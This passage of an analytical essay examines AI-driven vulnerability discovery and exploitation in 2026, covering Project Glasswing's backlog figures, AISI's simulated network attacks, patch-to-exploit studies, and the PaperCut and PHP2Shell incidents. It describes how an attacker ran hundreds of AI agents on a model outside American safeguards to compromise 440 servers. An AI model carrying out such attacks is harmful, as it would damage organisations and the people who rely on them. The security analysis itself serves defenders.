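In April more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Readers can use it later to check that Anthropic already had the document in April, but not that the flaw it describes is real.

Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports by then and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, covers a larger sample of 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real flaws but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) to be high or critical.

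Those firms work with Anthropic. The maintainers of open-source programs, who are often volunteers, gave still lower ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers have rated only a small part of the total, so the exact gap is uncertain, but both comparisons suggest that the model usually finds real flaws and often overstates their severity.

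### Project Glasswing and its backlog

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined around the start of June. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that these organisations extended the project to the power, water and healthcare sectors.

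The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser and fixed them all. That was over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla owns its code, employs the people who repair it and sends updates straight to users.

Open-source projects had a harder time fixing flaws. Anthropic itself scanned more than a thousand of them, and each finding had to pass through a reviewer and a maintainer before anyone fixed it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first public count of reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures.

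| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Late August | 26,153 | about 2,300 in the public ledger | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The number of reports more than tripled between May and November, though the November figures include findings by other Claude models. The pace of repair hardly changed, with maintainers fixing about 3.4 flaws a day up to late August and about 3.1 a day after that. At three a day, they would need roughly four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November. The true backlog is smaller, because some of those reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

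In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: maintainers had only begun the usual 90-day period to make repairs, some fixes were missing from the count, and the people who check and repair software were already overloaded. The first reason no longer applied by late August, when all 1,596 reports in the May count were more than 90 days old and maintainers had fixed at most 421 of the reported flaws, about a quarter. The overload looks like the main cause. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

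Human review also delayed the findings before they reached maintainers. In October Anthropic started a free service, OSS Scanner, that sends the model's reports to consenting projects without human review. Professional testers had examined 97 serious findings from an early version. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong.

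Maintainers' experience has varied more than that test suggests. According to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), a Russian news report, the encryption project wolfSSL received 74 reports and found only two false. The article also says that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, credited the scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years. A month later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Stenberg had examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 described no security flaw. OSS Scanner removes the queue for outside reviewers by having maintainers do the reviewing instead.

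Infosecurity Magazine's article mainly covers a second count by Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck. Among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger in November, he found 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 fixes. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since Anthropic reveals the details of a finding only when its disclosure period ends, and Anthropic's own total was 629. Garrity's point about duplicates is stronger, because Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if somebody else has already reported it or the maintainer will never fix it (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The 94.2 per cent true-positive rate that Anthropic gave in November therefore measures whether the flaws are real, and the share that are both new and worth fixing is lower.

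### The simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to measure how far a model could get once it was inside. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model finished all 32 steps of a simulated attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5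 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts each are too few to rank two models that succeed three and six times. If the models were equally good and completed nine of the twenty attempts in total, a split at least that uneven would occur about 37 per cent of the time. The completion of the second simulation is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

The test also left out active defence. The model began with access to the network, and there were no defensive tools, nobody watching for intruders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In the sudden-exploitation threat model, the attacker has to finish before the defender adapts. A simulation without a defender can show how far the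 attacker gets, but not whether it would finish in time.

### A jump or a point on a trend

AI systems were finding software flaws before Mythos Preview. Google's Big Sleep found an exploitable one in the database program SQLite in 2024. In 2025, XBOW's automated tester reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a site that pays people for reporting flaws. Opus 4.6 found 500 zero-days in early 2026. Mythos Preview could continue this trend or break from it.

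AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for security tasks was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research of 5.7 months since 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a one-off jump or a new, faster trend. AISI's tasks had become too easy to settle the question, since only six take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

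Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that the announcement had treated together. For one of them, writing exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5 but weaker than the version partners received.

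The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. At 21 large organisations, newly published serious flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the project, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The security company AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a published flaw is easier than discovering it. Stenberg's project, curl, was a harder test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview made five reports about curl, and one was a genuine flaw of low severity.

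The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called it simply untrue that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without the details behind them. The objection about secrecy was fair in June. His post gives no evidence for the comparison with other models, though Epoch AI's findings are compatible with it. Those findings do not support extending his claim to exploits, where the 181 successes against two are hard to explain by spending because Anthropic was repeating the same experiment.

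Mythos Preview was probably a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, and a large, well-funded application of an existing ability to find them. The jump put it seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which is a modest change for defenders to plan around. If that trend had continued, a model this good at exploitation would have arrived by about the end of 2026 anyway.

### Finding flaws without fixing them

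In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, a flaw that the defender finds is no longer any use to the attacker. Glasswing's figures show how much that leaves out, since most of the flaws it found went from unknown to known but still unfixed. The model needs one more term. Let f be the share of its findings that the defender actually fixes. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws is then:

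E[S] = A × (N − f × D)/N

N is the number of flaws, A is the number the attacker finds, and D is the number the defender finds. As of November, maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about one in eight. For a program with 100 flaws, the table compares a defender who fixes that share with one who fixes everything.

| Flaws that each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all its findings | Usable if it fixes one in eight |
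|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

The middle column rises and then falls, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. When the defender fixes only one in eight of the flaws it finds, more searching on both sides helps the attacker at every level. By this formula, more searching eventually hurts the attacker only if the defender fixes more than half of what it finds. Mozilla was well above half in April, and the open-source projects as a group were far below it in November. One in eight is the share fixed at one point in time, however, and that share will rise if maintainers catch up.

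Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most in the long run. They draw a comparison with fuzzers, tools that test programs with random input. People feared fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is reasonable for new code, which developers can search for flaws before release. It is less reassuring about old code during the transition, a period that Carlini and colleagues concede may be "tumultuous".

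Giving defenders first use helps only until attackers have a similar model, and that period appears to be short. In October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on Linux, the operating system of most servers, to find flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that it produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each. OpenAI was acting as a defender, but its result shows that a second company could develop a similar capability within about six months. Models that anyone can download are also close behind. AISI put their lag in security skills at six to ten months in 2025 and has since found a smaller gap.

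Different searchers finding the same flaws would lessen this problem if defenders fixed what they found. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, have seen several cases where a researcher independently found a flaw that an AI tool had already found. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Nobody has measured how often such rediscovery happens overall, but these cases suggest that RAND's old rate of 5.7 per cent a year may no longer be a reliable guide. Someone else is increasingly likely to find a flaw while a report of it waits months for review.

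### From a fix to an installed fix

Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainer has fixed it, so its count leaves out the patch gap, during which a published fix can show attackers where to look. For example, Anthropic discovered a flaw that could give an outsider control of some Linux servers. Linux's developers had fixed it by mid-October, but on 31 October two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, counted about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers and saw signs that someone was already looking for them.

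The number of fixes has itself become a burden. By mid-November 2026, Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes that year, and its November update alone contained nearly 1,100. In 2025 it averaged about 100 a month. Administrators have reason to test updates before installing them. Microsoft's April update, for example, could make some servers restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install repairs written by AI agents before its own engineers have finished checking them. This shortens the patch gap but shifts the risk of a bad repair to the customer.

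Most of these flaws will never hurt anyone. About 95,000 flaws received an official identifier in 2026 up to mid-November, and only about 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. An administrator who cannot install every patch can start with the patches for those. But the list includes a flaw only after somebody notices an attack that uses it, so it omits flaws that attackers are saving for a crisis.

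Anthropic has argued that looking for flaws one at a time scales badly. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to outsiders. OpenSSH responded with a version in which about a fifth of the code can no longer be reached before a user logs in. Such a change blocks outsiders from every flaw in the closed-off code, including those nobody has found, and maintainers only have to make it once.

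## PaperCut and PHP in 2026: attacks faster than patching

Attackers can find a flaw from its patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program and working back from the changes to the mistake. For years this took skilled people days or weeks. WannaCry broke out 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 study by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws with published fixes. By the middle of 2026, AI models could find a flaw from its patch in hours.

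### Turning patches into exploits

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models do this. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that many owners have not yet patched. The study used 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Six models each got three attempts at each patch. They could read the changed source code and run the software from before and after the fix, but they had no internet access and no description of the flaw.

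The models first had to write a program that crashed the old version but not the new one, which proved they had found the right flaw. They then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file outside the reach of any JavaScript program.

A second test used 21 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code, so the models had to compare the compiled files. In this test, an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

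| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: patches turned into a crash | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: patches turned into a crash | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: working exploits | 8 | 0 |

Older models did worse. Opus 4.5 crashed Firefox using two of the 18 patches, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one Firefox exploit each. Mythos Preview, which had already stood out for exploiting unknown flaws, was also more consistent than Opus 4.8. When Xiao and colleagues gave it fifty attempts at each Firefox patch, it succeeded every time on seven of them, while Opus 4.8 did so on only one.

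Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. On Windows, it produced the first crash in 31 minutes and the last within six hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. SecurityWeek reports that they were all ready within 18 hours. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) says the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, but Axios may have confused this with the time to the last crash, which was similar.

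Firefox users were exposed for longer than these times suggest, because Mozilla publishes a fix in its source code before shipping it to users. The median wait for the patches in the study was 19 days. Mozilla has since started shipping small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. If fixes arrive evenly through the week, they still wait three or four days on average, many times longer than Mythos Preview needed for its first exploit.

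The Windows test also included flaws that defenders know about but dismiss. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. The ratings are based on the assumption that the attacker is human, so an administrator who uses them to decide which patches can wait is relying on that assumption too.

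The study measures only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other protections. The Windows exploits require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, and the times reported for them exclude about two hours in which conventional tools took the files apart. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards on its public models. Xiao and colleagues also left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

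### Four hours to the first PaperCut break-in

Less than three months later, an attacker used AI for most of those remaining steps. PaperCut sells software that schools and companies run on their own servers to manage printing. It issued emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for two flaws that together let an outsider take over the server. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*.

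The security company GreyNoise had been watching one attacker's server since July and reconstructed what happened on it. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, a "likely Russian-speaking" actor created an empty workspace and downloaded PaperCut's advisory along with the unpatched and patched versions of the software. GreyNoise dates the comparison of the two versions and the first exploits to 15:54. The actor then built a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server, while a parallel process compiled lists of targets. At 18:39, just under four hours after starting, the actor made its first break-in, at an organisation in Australia. By 21:00 it had domain administrator rights there, which gave it control over every account and machine on the organisation's Windows network.

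The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model run commands, but the model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the safeguards on American companies' models did not block them.

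Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* supports this account. Blackpoint traced an incident to the same server, where the actor had left a directory of files open to anyone. The files included the version comparisons, the target lists and records of failed attempts that the software would retry. The earliest file dated from 31 August.

The actor did not fully control the agents. It gave them a list of 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, yet GreyNoise's victim table includes 20 servers in eight of those countries. GreyNoise does not know why the agents deviated from the list.

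The "four hours" is the time the attacker spent working. Defenders had longer, because the patch had been public for four days when the attacker started, and the mass break-ins came most of a day later. An organisation that installed emergency patches within three days would have been safe from this attacker, though not from whoever had exploited the flaws before the patch.

### PHP2Shell: the secret that leaked before the patch

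In October, a much larger group of defenders had less warning. About 70 per cent of websites whose programming language is known use PHP. Two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

One flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data. PHP then jumps straight to a cleanup routine that treats the half-built data as complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. An attacker can exploit this error by sending the right request.

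A developer had found the first signs of this problem in 2024, the year of PHP's first outside security audit in years. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's upkeep, says the work stopped and restarted for months because its security team feared publishing a wrong fix and had many other duties (ABC Color, *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores*, 2026). Tom's Hardware adds that the team was not concerned about the problem at first, and that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

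That judgement changed in the summer of 2026. The security company Calif began an audit in July, and a researcher reported that an attacker could use the memory problem, which PHP's maintainers already had on record, to run code remotely. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause on the same day. The Google-owned security company Wiz reported another way to attack PHP on 24 August. According to Wiz, in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the flaws had existed for decades, but exploiting them required a chain of steps that human researchers could barely manage, and AI models made that much easier.

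The maintainers prepared a patch in secret and gave it in advance to the companies that package PHP for their customers, so that everyone could update at once. The table combines the foundation's timeline, from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with Amazon's observations, from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

| Time (UTC), October 2026 | Event |
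|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official identifiers start to spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP brings the patch forward by a day, to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit at work |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | More attempts begin to reach Amazon's decoys |
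| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard releases corrected software more than six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP publishes the patch |

Amazon's CJ Moses reports that the attempt on 17 October came through a commercial anonymisation network. Nobody has explained the attempt, and Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. The details may have leaked, since many people had the patch before its release. The attacker may also have found the flaws independently, given that Calif and OpenAI had reported the same cause on the same day.

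The later attempts are easier to explain. They began about eleven hours after the identifiers leaked and six hours after Calif's video, before any version of the patch was available to study. Attackers with capable tools may need only a hint about which program contains a serious flaw, though some of these attackers could have had better information. Amazon could not tell whether the attempts would have worked on real websites.

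Chainguard's early release protected its own customers but gave attackers a corrected copy to compare with the old one while most other users still had no patch. The foundation criticised the release for that reason. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the patch, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

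### Few confirmed break-ins

The attempts mostly failed. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly on Palo Alto firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet. According to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*, Sophos, another security company, reported a successful attack on a customer and then withdrew the report.

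Modern systems place a program's code and data at random positions in memory each time it starts, and an attacker has to know those positions to run code through PHP2Shell. Howard Hughes, of the security company LRQA, told ITPro that an attacker can't easily find them remotely without crashing the process. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* said that most of the exploits in circulation did not work reliably on real systems, and that many of their creators had let an AI write them.

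The security company VulnCheck built an exploit that works against several PHP releases even with the randomisation switched on. Attackers might also have read passwords or database credentials from a server's memory without running any code, so Hughes advises owners to treat any server that was exposed before patching as possibly compromised. Daniel Card, a security consultant, saw no sign of mass exploitation but warned that earlier break-ins may still come to light.

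Defenders also had faster measures than patching. Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on free plans, filters that blocked the known attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix at once. London's Metropolitan Police, several Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, as did the Australian cyber agency's website, which carried its advice on the flaws.

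Disconnecting a server reduces adaptation time to minutes, but the owner loses the service while it is off. The outage is bearable for an information page and much harder to bear for a hospital's records. Disconnecting is also a poor response to frequent alarms, particularly if most of them turn out like this one.

Patching did not fully solve the problem either. On 23 October, PHP warned of another route to the same kind of attack, which requires an unusual combination of settings. In its *News Archive* (2026), PHP advises administrators to switch off one feature until the next regular update.

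### What the average time to exploit measures

Security companies track this problem with time-to-exploit, the interval between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. GreyNoise reports that the average in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* "has gone negative", so Mandiant's figure of seven days for 2025 means that the first known attack came an average of seven days before the patch.

Patching can still come in time for most flaws even if, on average, attackers exploit flaws before the patch is released. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited 28.96 per cent of the flaws on its 2025 list of known exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, so about 71 per cent were first exploited later. If, to use invented intervals, attackers first used 29 per cent of flaws 60 days before the patch and the other 71 per cent 15 days after it, the average would be about minus seven days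 (0.29 × −60 + 0.71 × 15). Owners would still have had two weeks to install the patch for seven flaws in ten.

The average combines flaws that attackers use before a patch exists with flaws they use afterwards. Every day saved in patching helps if the attacks start after the patch is released. If they start earlier, faster patching cannot stop the first attacks, and the owner has to rely on other defences. A long-running zero-day can pull the average down by months without changing anything for the owner of an ordinary unpatched machine.

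The figure also records only the first attack. PaperCut and PHP2Shell would both count as negative numbers, since someone tried to exploit each flaw before its patch came out. But the actor that GreyNoise watched broke into 440 servers after PaperCut's patch, and Cloudflare saw most of the attempts on PHP after PHP's patch. The date of the first attack doesn't show when most owners were in danger in either case.

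The statistics record the first attack that somebody noticed, which may not be the first that happened. Amazon used its decoys' records to date the earliest PHP attempt to 17 October, but a company without decoys might have dated it to 20 or 21 October. Better monitoring therefore lowers the average even if attackers behave as before. The average also covers only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of those published.

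GreyNoise argues that defenders can get some warning by watching for surges in traffic aimed at a manufacturer's products. It matched 33 flaws with such surges. Surges from many scattered sources came 21.3 days ahead on average, and those from a few hosting companies came 7.5 days ahead. GreyNoise sells this kind of data, and its averages cover only matched cases, so administrators can't use them to estimate how many surges lead to nothing.

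### How many machines are still exposed

The effect of faster exploits depends on how quickly owners patch. Suppose half of the vulnerable machines have the patch by day 43, and owners patch the same share of the remaining machines each day. The share still exposed after t days is then 0.5^(t/43). Xiao and colleagues say Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic patching service for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's enrolled devices. If each device installed the patch as soon as it was offered, and the offer reached the same share of the remaining devices each day, the share exposed would be 0.1^(t/7).

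The percentages below are calculations from those two assumptions, not measurements.

| When the exploit is ready | Exposed if half are patched by day 43 | Exposed if 90% are patched by day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 63 | 36% | almost none |
| Day 7 | 89% | 10% |
| Day 1 | 98% | 72% |
| Hour 4 | 99.7% | 95% |

An attacker who needed nine weeks, slightly longer than WannaCry took, would have found about a third of the slow group's machines still vulnerable. One who needed a week would have found nine-tenths of them vulnerable. Cutting the time from a week to a day adds only nine percentage points to that share, and cutting it from a day to four hours adds less than two. These owners had therefore lost most of the protection they got from attackers' delay before anyone could write an exploit in hours.

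Cutting the time to an exploit from a week to a day matters most for the fast group, because it raises the share of the group's machines that the exploit reaches from a tenth to almost three-quarters. AI-written exploits therefore take more protection from organisations that patch promptly than from those that never did.

Real patching is less regular than either formula. Companies usually update a few machines first to check that nothing breaks, so almost no machines have the patch in the first hours. Windows Autopatch forces a restart only on day 11. Some owners never patch, so the slow group's curve would level off well above zero.

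### Organisations that patch last

Many of the owners who are slowest to patch face obstacles that faster attacks do not remove. Tom's Hardware reported that 73 per cent of PHP installations were running unsupported versions when the flaws became public. PHP released source-code fixes for three old versions, but these help only people who can build the software themselves or whose supplier builds it for them. Customers of shared web hosts had to wait for the host to patch. PHP also runs inside devices whose owners may not know it is there, and the forensics expert Hal Pomeranz predicted that many of these devices would never get a patch.

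Xiao and colleagues add industrial control systems and medical devices to the list. Operators of this equipment may be able to restart it only during scheduled maintenance, or may depend on the manufacturer for every change.

An organisation like this could once hope that no capable attacker would bother with it. In Böhme and Moore's model, it could leave a route open if using that route would cost an attacker more than it brought in. A school's print server was hardly worth weeks of an expert's time. But a $2,000 exploit, the average in Anthropic's Windows test, costs less than $5 per server if an attacker uses it on 440 servers, and agents can do much of the work at each victim. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 PaperCut servers. GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys PaperCut, and an attack this cheap can be aimed at everyone, so the attacker need not have chosen schools.

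Slow patchers therefore lose little when new exploits appear faster, but a good deal when exploits become cheaper. The table above cannot show this because it counts exposed machines, not the attackers who will try to break into them.

### What stopped the attackers after the first break-in

Neither event supports the view that an unpatched flaw means a lost network. On the PaperCut servers, GreyNoise counted how far the agents got:

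| Stage reached | Servers |
|---|---|
| Broken into | 440 |
| Agents collected passwords or other credentials | 280 |
| Agents obtained secrets of the operating system or network | 147 |
| Agents gained domain administrator rights | 12 |

The agents took over the whole network at about 3 per cent of the victims. In each of those cases GreyNoise found one of three other weaknesses. Some servers held an administrator's credentials in memory, some networks still lacked patches from 2021, and some organisations ran PaperCut with administrator rights or on the machine that controlled the network. An organisation could have corrected all three without knowing about the new flaws. Cloudflare's filter blocked the attack on at least one target.

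The number is low partly because the actor chose to leave many victims alone for days after breaking in. GreyNoise stopped observing before it could learn whether the actor meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access. Some of the networks behind the 147 servers whose secrets the actor held might have been compromised later.

Where the second barrier was missing, the agents went from the first break-in to full control in between five and 144 minutes, and at one American high school they took seven. Someone who reads an alert a few hours later is too late to stop them. An organisation that patches slowly gets more protection from barriers that are already in place, such as a print server without administrator rights, than from a promise to react faster. In ITPro, Card similarly advises organisations to assume that unknown flaws exist and to set up each server so that a single flaw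 gains an attacker very little. He adds that this advice is not new and that most organisations do not follow it.

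## When the model holds: the cases compared

The PaperCut attacker broke into 440 servers but took over the whole network at only about 3 per cent of the victims. In most of the other attacks, the attacker also got in and the defender recovered. The table compares twelve cases on six conditions, which split the chain of four claims into smaller steps. In the fifth column, "no depth" means the defender had little protection behind its first line of defence, and "shared flaw" means many targets had the same weakness.

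| Case | Coverage is uneven | Attacker finds the weakness first | Effort can be concentrated | Exploitation outruns adaptation | No depth, or a shared flaw | Decisive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cajamarca, 1532 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No depth | Partly |
| Ardennes, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No depth | Yes |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the raid | Neither | No |
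| Ardennes, 1944 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Neither | No |
| Evolved radio | Yes | Yes, by blind search | Not tested | Not tested | Neither | No attack |
| Slammer, 2003 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Shared flaw | No |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Shared flaw | No |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Shared flaw | No |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2018 | Yes | No, as far as anyone knows | Partly | Not known | Shared flaw | None known |
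| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes | No, defenders did | In tests | Not tested | Shared flaws | No attack |
| PaperCut, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Shared flaw, and no depth in a few networks | None known |
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Mostly no | Shared flaw | None known |

Coverage was uneven in every case, so that condition cannot explain why some attackers gained more than others. The column of "yes" entries is unsurprising, since an unguarded weakness is why people tell these stories.

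Several other entries are open to dispute. Slammer, WannaCry and PaperCut have a "no" in the second column because a fix was already public when each attack began. (The PaperCut entry refers to the attacker that GreyNoise watched.) All three attacks still reached many machines, because an attacker only needs to reach a machine before its owner fixes the weakness. Who discovered the weakness matters much less.

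Pearl Harbor has "neither" in the table's fifth column, although the battleships were moored close together without torpedo nets, because the fleet had depth in its carriers and repair yards. Even permanently destroying two battleships does not give the attacker a decisive gain if the defender can still rebuild its strength and win.

The Inca Empire is harder to classify. It had plenty of soldiers but lacked depth in command, since nobody was ready to take over when the Spaniards captured Atahualpa. The rating for the gain is "partly" because the Spaniards kept what they won in the following months but needed forty years to finish the conquest.

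Iran seems to have repaired the damage from Stuxnet quickly, even though the attack stayed hidden for a long time. Stuxnet therefore doesn't clearly count as outrunning the defender's adaptation, since a defender can sometimes recover from an attack it does not understand.

### Getting in and winning

Three quantities help to separate a breach from a decisive gain. Let B be the time the attacker needs to get in, C the further time it needs to turn the breach into something irreversible, and D the defender's adaptation time. A breach requires B < D. A decisive gain requires:

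B + C < D

Depth lengthens C because the attacker has more barriers to pass. Mobile reserves shorten D. If the defender can restore everything the attacker damages, C is infinite, and the gain will not be decisive however quickly the attacker gets in.

Both Ardennes offensives began with a breakthrough in a weakly held sector, so the difference between them was in C and D. The Germans won the race to the coast in 1940 but lost the race to the Meuse in 1944. That year, poor roads and scarce fuel lengthened C while Eisenhower's reserves shortened D, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed to the German failure.

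Slammer made B almost as short as possible, but it carried no harmful payload, so it could not complete the second step. A version that erased hard drives would have had a very short C, but only against owners without backups.

The PaperCut case is a cleaner comparison than two battles fought four years apart, because one attacker used the same flaws against every victim in the same few days. The agents took full control only where a second barrier was missing, and they did so in less than two and a half hours. The attacker also left many victims alone for days, so missing barriers do not fully explain why the outcomes differed.

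A shared flaw lets one attack reach many targets, and a lack of depth in the defense lets the attacker keep its gains. In the table, every gain that was even partly decisive came against defenders without depth, and a shared flaw alone never produced one.

Two cases are a weak basis for a rule, and hindsight may have influenced how they are classified. Anyone who knows that France fell is likely to describe its defences as shallow. For 1940, at least, some evidence predates the outcome, since Gamelin had already assigned his best mobile reserve to the Netherlands. Both cases are also older than computing. No computer attack in the table is known to have produced a decisive gain, so a writer who uses Cajamarca or Sedan to predict one assumes that the same conditions can arise in a network.

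### How often surprise succeeds

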